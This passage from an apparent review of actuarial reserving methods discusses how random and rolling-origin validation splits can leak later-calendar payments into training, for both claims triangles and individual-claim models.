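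Random splits are still in use. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Loss Reserving and Risk Capital Analysis* (2024) trains on triangles from several companies and randomly splits the training data into 80% for fitting and 20% for validation, with an early-stopping patience of 100 epochs. It keeps cells for the same accident year and delay together across companies, so one company's payments can't reveal another's for the same cell. But the training set can still contain payments from later calendar years than some in the validation set.

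Other work extends the method from triangles to individual claims. A notebook from the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries uses rolling-origin cross-validation to tune a mixture density network on simulated claims. *Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) argues that the method doesn't carry over directly. In a triangle, the origin is a diagonal that separates earlier payments from later ones. For a single claim, the paper takes the origin to be the date of the accident or of its notification. Splitting by either date ignores how the claim develops afterwards, so an old claim in the training set could include payments made long after the cut. The paper proposes a "rolling settlement" approach instead.
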